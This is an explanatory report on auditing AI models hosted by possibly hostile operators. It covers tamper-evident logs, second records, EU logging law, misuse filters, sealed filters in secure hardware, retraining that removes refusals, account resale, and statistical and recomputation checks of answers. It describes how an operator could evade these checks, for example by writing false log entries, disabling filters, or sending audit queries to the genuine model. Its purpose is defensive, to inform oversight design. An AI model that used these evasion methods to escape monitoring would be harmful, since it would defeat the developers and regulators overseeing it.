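Cryptography protects an entry once it is written, but it can't show that an entry is missing or false. Zhao points out that financial auditors make a similar distinction. They check that recorded events happened, and separately that the books record every event. For the second check, they start from documents held by outsiders and look for the matching entries.

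### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones:

fingerprint *n* = Hash(fingerprint *n* − 1 ‖ entry *n*)

A security chip uses the same calculation to measure start-up software, with programs in place of log entries. If someone alters entry 400,000, its fingerprint changes, and so do the 600,000 fingerprints that follow. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

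On its own, the chain does little against the operator, who has all the entries and can alter one and recalculate every later fingerprint within seconds, producing a chain as valid as the original. Signing the chain doesn't help if the operator holds the signing key. The change can be detected only if someone outside the operator's control has kept a fingerprint from before the change. Since a fingerprint is only 32 bytes, the developer could ask for one every minute, and the operator could then rewrite at most the last 700 or so entries undetected.

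Long chains are also slow to check, because the developer has to work through every later entry to confirm that the technician's request is still in the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event, while their own method needed 3 KB.

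They used a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses nearly the same structure. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it with two formulas:

leaf = Hash(0 ‖ entry)

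parent = Hash(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a hash from inside the tree as an entry.

Proving that the fourth entry is in a log of seven takes three hashes. The developer hashes the entry and combines the result with the hash of the third entry, then with the hash covering the first two, then with the hash covering the last three. If the final hash equals the root, the entry is in the log. Each step up the tree roughly doubles the number of entries covered, so 20 steps are enough for 1,048,576 entries. Proving that an entry is among the million that the data centre writes in a day therefore takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the month's 30 million entries, it takes 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

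The operator can use the same tree to prove that it has only added to the log. If the developer kept yesterday's root, a similarly short list of hashes is enough to prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator who has removed or altered an old entry cannot produce that proof.

All of this takes little computation. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, about 150 times the traffic in the data centre. But somebody has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator can safely tamper with any entry it knows nobody will check, so they assume at least one incorruptible auditor.

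### Entries made before a break-in

Sometimes a machine cannot send its fingerprints out quickly. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that is trustworthy now but that an attacker may take over later. The log has forward integrity, which means that an attacker cannot undetectably alter entries from before the takeover.

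The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it does the following:

1. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the log so far.
2. It hashes the key to produce the next one.
3. It permanently erases the old key.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 600,000 finds the key for entry 600,001. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge the first 600,000 entries. The attacker can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer has the starting key and will detect the loss when it next checks the log.

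The remaining 400,000 entries of that day have no such protection, because the attacker now has the current key and can calculate all the later ones. From then on, Schneier and Kelsey write, the machine will log "whatever the attacker wants it to write". The earlier entries are still useful for investigating a break-in at an honest company, because intruders often take their first steps before they fully control the machine, and the log preserves those steps.

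A hostile operator can defeat the method by keeping a copy of the first key, which lets it recalculate every later key and rewrite the whole day's log. Forward integrity depends on the machine having been trustworthy at some point, and the developer cannot know whether this was ever true of the data centre abroad.

Schneier and Kelsey also observed that a machine with a fast, reliable connection does not need their scheme, because it can send each entry to a trusted computer straight away. The data centre has such a connection, and if each entry is 4 kilobytes, a day's log is 4 gigabytes, which is easy to send. Where customers' privacy rules out sending the content, the host can send fingerprints instead. Either way, the operator has to commit to its version of events almost immediately.

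### Different logs for different readers

An operator could keep two logs, showing the developer one that omits 100 dangerous requests and its own government a complete one. Each would be a valid Merkle tree with its own root, and every proof would succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency has this weakness, since a dishonest log operator can show different users inconsistent views. They leave the solution to other work and say that users must meanwhile treat each log as a trusted third party.

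The deception fails as soon as the two readers compare roots. Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that receives each new root, checks that the root extends the last one it saw, and signs it. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures, so an operator can maintain two histories only by corrupting several witnesses. Witnesses see hashes, not requests, so even a competitor could serve as one.

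The data centre could also publish the roots where everyone can see them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that posts its roots to a public blockchain. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, without false alarms. Recording an event took an extra 48 microseconds (median) and 512 bytes. For a million requests a day, that would add up to 48 seconds of delay and about half a gigabyte of storage. Posting a root after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so the data centre would pay $23 a day. If it posted after every 10,000 events, roughly every 14 minutes, it would pay 23 cents a day.

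The blockchain is worth the added complexity mainly when the parties cannot agree on a neutral intermediary. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that otherwise an ordinary public log or a time-stamping service may be simpler and cheaper. A developer and an operator who already have a contract could name a few witnesses in it.

A published root also does not preserve the log behind it. The operator can lose the file or refuse to hand it over, leaving the developer with a 32-byte root from which it cannot reconstruct any requests. Either would be suspicious, but honest companies also lose data to storage failures.

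### A flawless log kept by a liar

Suppose the operator of the data centre decides, before the service opens, to hide 100 dangerous requests a day. The model answers them, and the logging program records each one as an invented question about storing solvents. The log still has the expected million entries. The host deletes its old keys on schedule, and five honest witnesses sign a new root every minute. The developer picks 1,000 entries at random and receives a correct proof for each.

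Every check succeeds because the operator never changed the log after writing it. The proofs establish that the operator gave everyone the same account and did not alter it later, but they would look the same whether that account was true or false.

Zhao formalizes this argument with two possible histories that leave exactly the same log. In one, the operator obeyed the rules. In the other, it broke them and left the violation out of the log. Any procedure that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, and either "obeyed" or "violated" would be wrong for one of them, so a reliable procedure can only return "undecided". Adding hashes or signatures to the same entries does not help, because those would also be identical in both histories. Zhao's proof assumes the operator can omit events but not invent them, so a developer who fears both is in a worse position.

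In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) experimented with harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write the record of what the agents did. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records, omitting a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

A developer can't rely on its reviewers to notice that a record has been altered. In a separate test, the researchers made one careful alteration in each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The AI model with the highest detection rate flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Reviewers who have to read 1,000 cases a day are unlikely to do better.

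A tamper-evident log still makes lying riskier, because the operator has to write any false entries at the time, before it knows what anyone will discover. If it leaves out a request and the police later find the model's answer on a suspect's laptop, it cannot insert the request without leaving evidence of the change. With an ordinary log, it could add the request afterward and blame a filter for letting it through.

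The developer can also put the logging program in the same trusted execution environment as the model, so that the model cannot answer until the program has logged the request. If the hardware's protections work, the operator cannot keep a request that reaches that model out of the log. The log is then only as reliable as the attestation, which an operator with physical access may be able to defeat.

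### A second record in other hands

The obvious remedy is a record that the operator does not write. In a worked example by Zhao, a company's agent keeps a signed, chained log that shows three emails with attachments and passes every check. The company's mail gateway, which other staff run, shows a fourth, which no examination of the agent's log could have revealed.

Dai and colleagues tested this remedy too. They kept a separate ledger of the messages between each harness and its model, then compared it with the harness's own record. They treated entries missing from the harness's record as omissions and entries missing from the ledger as inventions. On a set of runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set, it detected 109 of 115 alterations.

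It also found a fault nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepted only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. That fault or a similar one left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, yet all of those records looked complete. In the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the harness wrote records, so ordinary users of these systems have no second record that would reveal such gaps.

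In these experiments, the second ledger was in the researchers' own test environment. In the data centre abroad, the operator controls the equivalent position between the programs and the model, so it would also control a ledger kept there. The developer needs a record from outside the data centre, which two groups could keep.

Customers can check the log for gaps if the host sends a signed receipt with each answer, containing a hash of the request and answer and a promise to log them. Certificate Transparency similarly returns a signed timestamp for each certificate a log accepts, which is evidence against the log's operator if the operator later cannot prove that the certificate is in the log. If the host left out 1% of requests at random and 300 customers each checked one receipt, the chance that at least one would find a gap is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

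The 100 dangerous requests make up only 0.01% of the traffic, so 300 random checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one. The people who sent them also have no reason to check the log and would rather throw their receipts away. Customers' receipts are therefore good evidence that the operator treats honest customers properly, but weak evidence about misuse. Certificate Transparency avoids much of this problem because browsers can refuse an unlogged certificate, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon will accept an unlogged answer.

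If the developer runs the account check on its own servers and issues a one-time pass for each request, it knows how many requests it approved. If it issued 1,000,000 passes in a day and the log had only 999,900 entries, it would know that requests were missing from the log, whether or not the customers wanted this known. A count would miss invented entries that replaced real ones, because the totals would still match. To catch those, the developer could have the customer's software send it a hash of each request, about 32 megabytes a day, and check each hash against the log.

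Comparing individual requests also helps a developer tell innocent differences from deception, which it could not do from totals alone. If a network fault cuts off one request in 10,000 partway through, the records will disagree about 100 times a day, which is as many requests as the operator wants to hide. Logging programs can also drop entries when they are busy, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats completeness under real load as a separate research question.

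An operator that has the weights in usable form could serve some customers privately, without passes or receipts. The developer's records and the honest customers' receipts would still match the log exactly, because neither group would see this traffic.

Agents that act on the outside world leave more traces than models that only answer questions, because somebody receives the email or the payment. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent uses sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log with witnesses. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without the service's key. Each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and took up about 467 bytes. A thief could steal a signing key, as happened to Microsoft, and use it to backdate receipts, so the system judges each receipt by when the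 log received it.

Figuera acknowledges several gaps. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. A service could conspire with the operator. The public log could return ten valid receipts and withhold another ten, unless the owner downloads the whole log or checks several logs. As of May 2026, no services had adopted the system, and they had little incentive to do so.

Even a real mismatch may not show who is at fault. In Zhao's example, the agent might have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, or a person might have used the same account. Still, a second record can prove misconduct more easily than good conduct, because a single authenticated request missing from the log shows that the log is incomplete, while evidence that it is complete must cover every request.

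### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most prominent legal duties to keep AI logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the companies that provide or use such systems to keep the logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A general model that answers a technician's question about solvents would probably not count as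 high-risk.

Article 12 does not require a hash chain, a witness or a second record. Zhao criticises it for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The restriction to logs under a company's control is also awkward when somebody else runs the machines, because the developer may not control the log, and a data-centre company that only rents out servers would usually be neither the provider nor the user of the AI system.

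The logging articles do not mention an operator who falsifies the record, but the law covers that operator indirectly. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a company faces a fine if it gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The 2024 Act set the maximum for such offences at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Office can also order inspections and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses one. These rules give companies a reason to keep honest records, but the regulator has to discover a falsehood before it can penalise it, and a flawless false log would contain no evidence of one.

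NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has a similar gap. It calls for protecting logs against unauthorised changes and deletions, but on a hostile host the operator decides who is authorised.

In September 2026, a more detailed European standard on AI logging was awaiting approval, and an international one had reached its final draft. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, already requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But its minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient, which are needed to match an entry to a mail gateway's record. Zhao wants standards to require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action, and a routine comparison of the two records.

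## Misuse filters and trained refusals on someone else's machines

A log helps only after the model has answered. Misuse filters and trained refusals are meant to prevent the dangerous answer, so a host that bypasses them does harm at once. A developer's ability to rely on a filter depends largely on whose machine runs it. Refusals are part of the model's weights, so it matters who holds a usable copy of those weights.

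Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. It also uses filters to check each exchange as it happens, and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. The company accepts that none of these is a perfect defence alone. The filters also check every request to Fable 5.1. If they block a request to either model, a less capable Opus model may answer instead, and Anthropic intends the user to see the switch.

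Honest users have good reason to complain when a filter is too strict. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology filter to interrupt far fewer harmless requests. A filter that someone has switched off causes no complaints, because the technician with the question about solvents and a person who wanted help with a weapon both get answers from the stronger model and are satisfied.

### Who runs the filter

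The table compares three places where a filter can run, with Amazon Bedrock as the example of a third-party cloud. It assumes that no trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the filter.

| | Developer's own servers | Third-party cloud | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the traffic | The developer's programs, and approved staff in limited cases | AWS's programs, and AWS staff for some flagged traffic | The customer |
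| Who keeps the logs | The developer | AWS | The customer, if anyone |
| Who can switch the filter off | The developer | AWS | The customer |
| Who would notice | The developer's staff | AWS's staff | The customer's staff |

In every column, the organisation that could switch the filter off is also the one best placed to notice that it is off. A developer can accept this on its own servers, where the remaining danger is an intruder or a dishonest employee, but on anyone else's machines it must rely on the organisation to report its own misconduct.

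The developer could run the filter on its own machines even if the model runs in a data centre abroad. Each customer's question would go to the developer first and reach the data centre only if it passed the filter, and the answer would return by the same route. This might add a few tenths of a second between continents. It would also give the developer access to every customer's text, which many companies refuse to allow. The filter also fails if an operator with usable weights serves some customers without routing their traffic through the developer.

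### What the cloud companies' terms require

On Bedrock, the monitoring depends on the model. AWS keeps all Fable traffic. For OpenAI's models, apart from a few open-weight ones, it keeps only what a filter has flagged, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it keeps nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses. If someone spread a dangerous project over 50 questions and the filter flagged none of them, a program could still find and connect all 50 in the Fable records, but AWS would have kept none of them if the person had used one of the other models.

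InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS has since replaced this with review by its own staff. This is better for customers' privacy, but Anthropic now depends on AWS to recognise misuse of its model and act on it. When AWS's programs find a likely violation, AWS may email the account holder for an explanation, and it can suspend the account if they don't reply.

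According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule for the company's strongest models, including Fable 5.2, also applies on Google's and Microsoft's platforms. When customers use Google's Agent Platform, the records stay in Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention for each subscription, so a company that has chosen zero retention needs a separate subscription for these models.

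As a temporary exception, eligible companies can use the Fable models with no retention until Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme is ready. On Bedrock, the exception lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic still runs its filters on each request, but nobody can search those companies' past traffic for patterns.

OpenAI also keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out of them. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the filters flag.

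These terms all govern what customers do, and they assume that the company running the machines will apply them. AWS's pages on retention and abuse detection describe no way for a developer to confirm that a review took place. A developer may reasonably take AWS's word, because AWS has a reputation and many contracts to lose, but the operator of the data centre abroad could sign the same terms and ignore them.

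### NVIDIA's division of roles

Some customers want a proprietary model on their own machines, and developers have been reluctant to hand over the weights. NVIDIA's reference design addresses this with encrypted weights that only attested software can unlock. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls and what the others should keep from it. The three most important parties are these:

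| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The weights, the approved software and the rules for releasing the key | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
| Company that owns the data | Who may use the model, where the answers go, what to log and for how long | Readable weights or the keys to them |
| Operator of the machines | Hardware, firmware, networks and storage | Readable weights, keys or the contents of protected memory |

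The restrictions stop the customer from copying the model and the developer from browsing the customer's files, but the design gives nobody the task of looking for misuse of the model. The company that owns the data decides who may use the model and what to record, so if that company misuses the model, it supervises itself. In a second version of the design, for Kubernetes (a system that manages programs across many servers), NVIDIA also relies on the operator to keep sensitive content out of the logs. This protects privacy, but it also removes another possible record of dangerous requests.

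The developer defines the approved software, so it can include a misuse filter and release the key only to software that contains the filter. As long as the hardware's protections hold, the customer cannot remove the filter without losing access to the model. However, the customer controls the connections out of the protected environment, so the developer may never learn that the filter blocked a request.

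One reason Anthropic gives for keeping records is that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one will work. Suppose a filter has a 2% chance of missing each variation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the developer learns of the attempts and closes the account after ten, the chance with the same filter is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

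A sealed filter could count blocked requests and lock users out without help from the developer. But it would need each user's identity, and in NVIDIA's design the program that identifies users runs on the customer's side.

### Secrecy from the host and secrecy from the developer

A developer that doesn't trust its host has good reason to let customers encrypt their requests so that only the program inside the TEE can read them. The technician's employer, for example, does not want the data centre's operator to learn about its chemical processes. But if the host can't read the requests, it can't check them for misuse. The developer can't either unless the program sends it a copy, which would expose customers' requests to the developer instead of the host.

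OpenPCC, the open design for private AI on ordinary servers, takes secrecy furthest. Its announcement on the Cloud Security Alliance site promises to hide requests and answers from all participants and keep users anonymous, so that nobody can steal the data or obtain it by subpoena. This would protect the technician very well, but it would equally protect a person planning an attack. A filter that detected the danger could block the request, but there would be no account to report.

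OpenAI and Anthropic both looked for a compromise in 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which programs look for patterns across related requests, whereas OpenAI's existing filters for zero-retention customers assessed each exchange separately. Private Safety Processing keeps the text on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with the customer's keys. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Anthropic's scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends the flags to the customer's staff instead.

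Both schemes suit an honest customer, who wants to know about misuse and will investigate it. If the customer is responsible for the misuse, Anthropic's flags tell the customer what it already knows. OpenAI would at least learn that something had happened, but it would have very little evidence for deciding how to respond.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that data hidden from a company's staff can still be visible to its systems, because the company's software must unlock and read the text wherever it is stored. The article also complains that neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for judging a request unsafe. OpenAI has since issued a technical paper, which answers part of the complaint but is the company's own description of its system, not an independent audit.

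### A filter that reports only flags

One proposed solution is to run the filter inside the TEE, where neither the host's staff nor the developer's can read the requests. For the technician's question, it would work roughly like this:

1. The technician's question arrives encrypted for the protected program.
2. The filter reads the question before the model does, and checks the answer before it leaves.
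3. If the filter finds nothing wrong, only the encrypted answer leaves the TEE.
4. If it finds a problem, the program blocks or reroutes the request and sends the developer a signed flag with the account number, category and severity, but none of the text.

Gloria Z suggests sending flagged requests to a second private AI system, which would decide how to handle them without anyone reading them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali argues that this kind of technology can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

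False alarms are probably the most serious difficulty in daily use. Suppose the filter in the data centre catches 95 of the day's 100 dangerous requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the roughly one million others. The developer receives about 1,095 flags, of which about 1,000 are false. Reviewers who can read the requests could sort the correct flags from the false ones. Reviewers who see only a label would know only that each flag has about a 9% chance of being right. If each flag came from a different account, closing all the flagged accounts would punish more than ten innocent customers for every guilty one.

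If a second AI system checking the flags cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, it would leave about 10 false flags and 90 true ones. But that result depends on the two systems making unrelated mistakes, and models trained on similar material may well misread the same question about solvents.

Customers will dispute some decisions. OpenAI lets them share the text to appeal, and an honest chemical company would probably do so. A dishonest one could supply a different, harmless question, unless the flag contained a hash of the original. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. When the customer also owns the host, this leaves the investigation to the party suspected of misuse.

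Customers also need to know what the filter reports. NVIDIA warns that its design does not protect against malicious software supplied by the model's developer, and a filter could in principle report trade secrets or political opinions as easily as content about weapons. Publishing the filter would let customers check what it reports, but it would also let people test ways to evade it in private. An outside auditor could examine it in confidence, as the evaluators at Banbury examined Huawei's code, though each examination would cover only one version.

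Filters change often. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had retrained its biology filter by August. Every new version has a new measurement, which somebody has to approve before the TEE will run that version. Careful review leaves the old filter's known gaps open for longer, but if approval is automatic, customers learn nothing about what they are accepting.

A hostile operator controls the network and the disks, so it could also discard the flags. The protected program could number them and send a signed report every minute, even when it had flagged nothing, so that a missing report would raise suspicion. Gogia observes that a system must remember something to detect behaviour over time, and here the memory would be encrypted files on the operator's disks, which the operator could delete. Gloria Z adds that a program present at launch may not run. The developer therefore has to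 check that the filter is there and that the software sends every request through it.

These look like solvable engineering problems when the cloud company is honest but might suffer a break-in. However, if the operator of the data centre abroad defeated the hardware's protections, it could read the prompts and might be able to forge reports that nothing is wrong.

### Refusals and possession of the weights

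Trained refusals avoid most of these problems because they need no separate filter or connection to the developer. A model on a hospital server with no internet access declines to explain how to make a nerve agent much as it would on the developer's own machines. The operator can't turn off these refusals in a settings file but does control the text that reaches the model, including any instructions the developer wanted to attach.

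An operator that has the weights in usable form can retrain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) summarises the evidence on how well refusals survive this. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a very small amount of further training, at trivial cost, could compromise a model's safety training. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that techniques meant to make models resist such tampering were still insufficient. The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, but the later finding is consistent with their results, as is the *International AI Safety Report*.

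The models Qi and colleagues retrained included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were not public. Gomes concludes that the weakness affects any model that outsiders may retrain, including through a developer's own service. That is right, but a developer running such a service can inspect the training material, test the retrained model and withdraw it, none of which is possible for a copy on somebody else's disks.

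A TEE set up to check the weights' hash would not load a retrained model, which would protect customers who insist on a signed statement. But an operator does not need a statement if it wants the retrained model for its own use or for customers who want a model without refusals.

A host may not even have to retrain the model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and only approved partners may use Mythos 5. If most of those safeguards are filters, as Anthropic's descriptions suggest, someone who ran Fable 5's weights without the filters would have something close to Mythos 5.

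Ansari finds that retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. The outside controls persist when an honest company operates them. For example, a cloud company that hosts a customer's retrained model can still filter its inputs and outputs. An operator that holds the weights and also runs the filters can remove both the trained refusals and the filters, so a developer that wants to rely on refusals abroad first has to keep the weights sealed.

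Gomes argues that restricting access to models can make matters worse, because people move from monitored services to unmonitored ones. People a developer has refused may also try to use someone else's account.

### Accounts with strangers behind them

Warning an account holder or closing the account works only if that person sent the flagged request. In illicit resale, someone with a valid account sells access to strangers without the developer's permission. Every request passes the account check because the key is genuine.

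Suppose 400 buyers share a reseller's account and each sends 50 requests a day. One buyer's 50 include ten dangerous ones, and the filter flags all ten, along with one in a thousand harmless requests. With a separate account, this buyer would produce about ten flags a day, while an ordinary user would produce one every 20 days. In the shared account, the ten flags are mixed with about 20 false alarms, so a reviewer sees about 30 flags among 20,000 requests. A busy company with an unusual project could easily produce the same pattern.

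If the developer closes the account, it cuts off 399 other people, and the guilty buyer can look for another reseller. Any warning it sends goes to the reseller. Limits on requests per account are also much less useful, because the reseller can buy a large allowance and divide it up.

Many companies legitimately build products on AI models and serve all their users through one account, so an account with many users isn't suspicious in itself. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. But OpenAI may find it hard to tell a reseller who ignores that duty from a company that takes it seriously.

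Stolen accounts cause similar trouble but are somewhat easier to find, because the account's behaviour changes after the theft and the victim may notice an unexpected bill. A reseller's account shows no such change, since it has carried strangers' traffic from the beginning, and its owner will not report it. Anthropic has seen thefts of business customers' credentials and considers them difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

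Some researchers want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari points out that this fits the training of models better than their use. A company that trains a large model is an identifiable customer with a long-running job. Requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often generated by programs, so verifying the account holder's identity does not establish who wrote a particular request.

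The operator of the data centre abroad could also be the reseller. If it signs up customers on the developer's behalf, it can open accounts under plausible names for people the developer would have refused. Each of their requests would carry a valid pass from the developer and appear in the log, but any flagged request would be traced to a customer who did not exist. The developer can prevent this by signing up customers itself, but a verified customer can still submit requests for somebody else.

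## Checking and stopping a model from outside the host

A sealed filter offers no protection once the operator has defeated the hardware that seals it. Overseers who doubt the hardware can rely only on what they can observe or withhold from outside. For example, a developer whose model runs in a foreign data centre can compare the answers sent out from there with answers it produces on its own machines. It can also look for something the model needs that the operator cannot supply, and withhold it.

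Most research on checking answers concerns companies that sell access to an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. A company has to do this often to save much money, which makes it easier to catch than an operator who alters a hundred answers in a million.

### Comparing answers statistically

Language models asked to pick at random from a list choose some options more often than others, and those options differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used this bias to test relays, services that resell access to many companies' models. They wrote five questions, each asking for a choice from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. They put each question 1,000 times to a trusted copy of the model the relay claimed to serve, then 50 times to the relay, and compared the answers.

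In an invented example, the genuine model picks seven 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute picks it 30% of the time. In 50 answers, the auditor would expect about 30 sevens from the genuine model and 15 from the substitute, and chance usually moves the count by only three or four. Miao and colleagues calculate how surprising the difference is for each question, then combine the five results so that one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones.

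The experiments covered 16 models, with each served in place of each of the others. In a closer study of four of the models, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the reference answers, which an auditor can reuse, cost less than a dollar.

The developer could run such a test every day from ordinary customer accounts. But 250 requests to pick a letter or a colour don't resemble a technician's question about solvents, so an operator might recognise them and send only those to the genuine model. The test can also raise a false alarm when somebody has only changed the model's standing instructions or settings, and its result doesn't show which change caused the difference.

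The test can also barely detect rare substitutions. If the operator replaces one answer in a thousand, the expected number of sevens falls from 30 to 29.985. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that an earlier statistical test failed when a substitute supplied 20% of the answers or fewer. Switching off a misuse filter also doesn't affect which colour the model prefers, so a host without any filters could pass every time.

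### Recomputing a random sample

The developer has its own copy of the weights, so it can check individual answers. It takes a request and its answer from the data centre's log, runs the same request on its own machines, and checks whether the logged answer is consistent with the result.

If the operator alters 0.1% of answers, 1,000 of the day's million are false. Each randomly chosen answer has a 99.9% chance of being genuine, so a developer who makes 3,000 random checks has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding nothing wrong and about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. The number of checks needed depends on the share of altered answers and hardly at all on the total, so 3,000 would also be enough for a billion requests.

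Checking a sample of 3,000 answers is cheap. If each answer is 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time), the sample contains 600,000 tokens. At the speed and price that Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small model on a GPU, checking it takes about 50 minutes and costs 72 cents. Finding rarer alterations takes more checks. If the operator alters only 100 answers a day, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the developer needs 30,000 to reach 95%. The developer could spread those checks over ten days if it can tolerate the delay.

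The calculation holds only if the operator cannot tell which answers the developer will check and does not hide any. The operator should therefore publish a fingerprint of the day's log before the developer draws its sample, and the developer should treat any entry the operator can't produce as a failed check. However, if the operator leaves some customers' answers out of the log, a larger sample of the log will not find them.

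An operator can also pass this test by running the model on invented questions about solvents and logging those questions and answers in place of the real ones. The developer's recomputation will match the log. Only a record from the customer's side would reveal the substitution.

The developer should also rerun the misuse filter on each sampled request. An answer that the filter should have blocked would pass a check of the model alone, because it still came from the right model.

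### Honest answers that differ

Two computers that haven't been tampered with can produce different answers from the same model and prompt. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and the number of requests they are handling, and the order slightly changes the rounding errors. Occasionally this changes the next token, after which the two answers can be completely different.

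The checker can avoid the problem by feeding the host's answer into its own copy of the model and testing, for each token, whether the copy would have generated the same token or nearly done so. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

*DiFR* (2025) tested this approach on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In one version, the host and the checker use the same random seed, which leaves the host little freedom in choosing tokens. When the checker's hardware and software closely matched the host's, this method reliably caught large and small deviations. When the check allowed for many different honest set-ups, it still caught severe compression of the weights but sometimes missed small changes to the setting that controls randomness. In another version, the host also sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal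 calculations, which lets the checker detect compression from very few answers.

The remaining tolerance gives a dishonest host some room to hide things. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. A separate verification server recomputes answers to look for hidden messages. The method does not stop the intruder from stealing the weights in other ways. It suits an honest company that has suffered a break-in, because the company can keep the verification server out of the intruder's reach.

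Customers and regulators usually do not have the weights, so they can't recompute anything. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose an auditor who poses as a customer, receives an answer, and only then asks the host to prove how it produced it. Their check can miss most altered answers and still work, as their formula for a 95% chance of detection shows:

number of checks = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *share of answers altered* × *chance that a check detects an altered answer*)

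If the host alters 10% of answers and a check detects an altered answer only 1% of the time, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching an alteration, and the auditor again needs about 3,000 checks. If the host alters 0.1% of answers, the auditor needs about 300,000.

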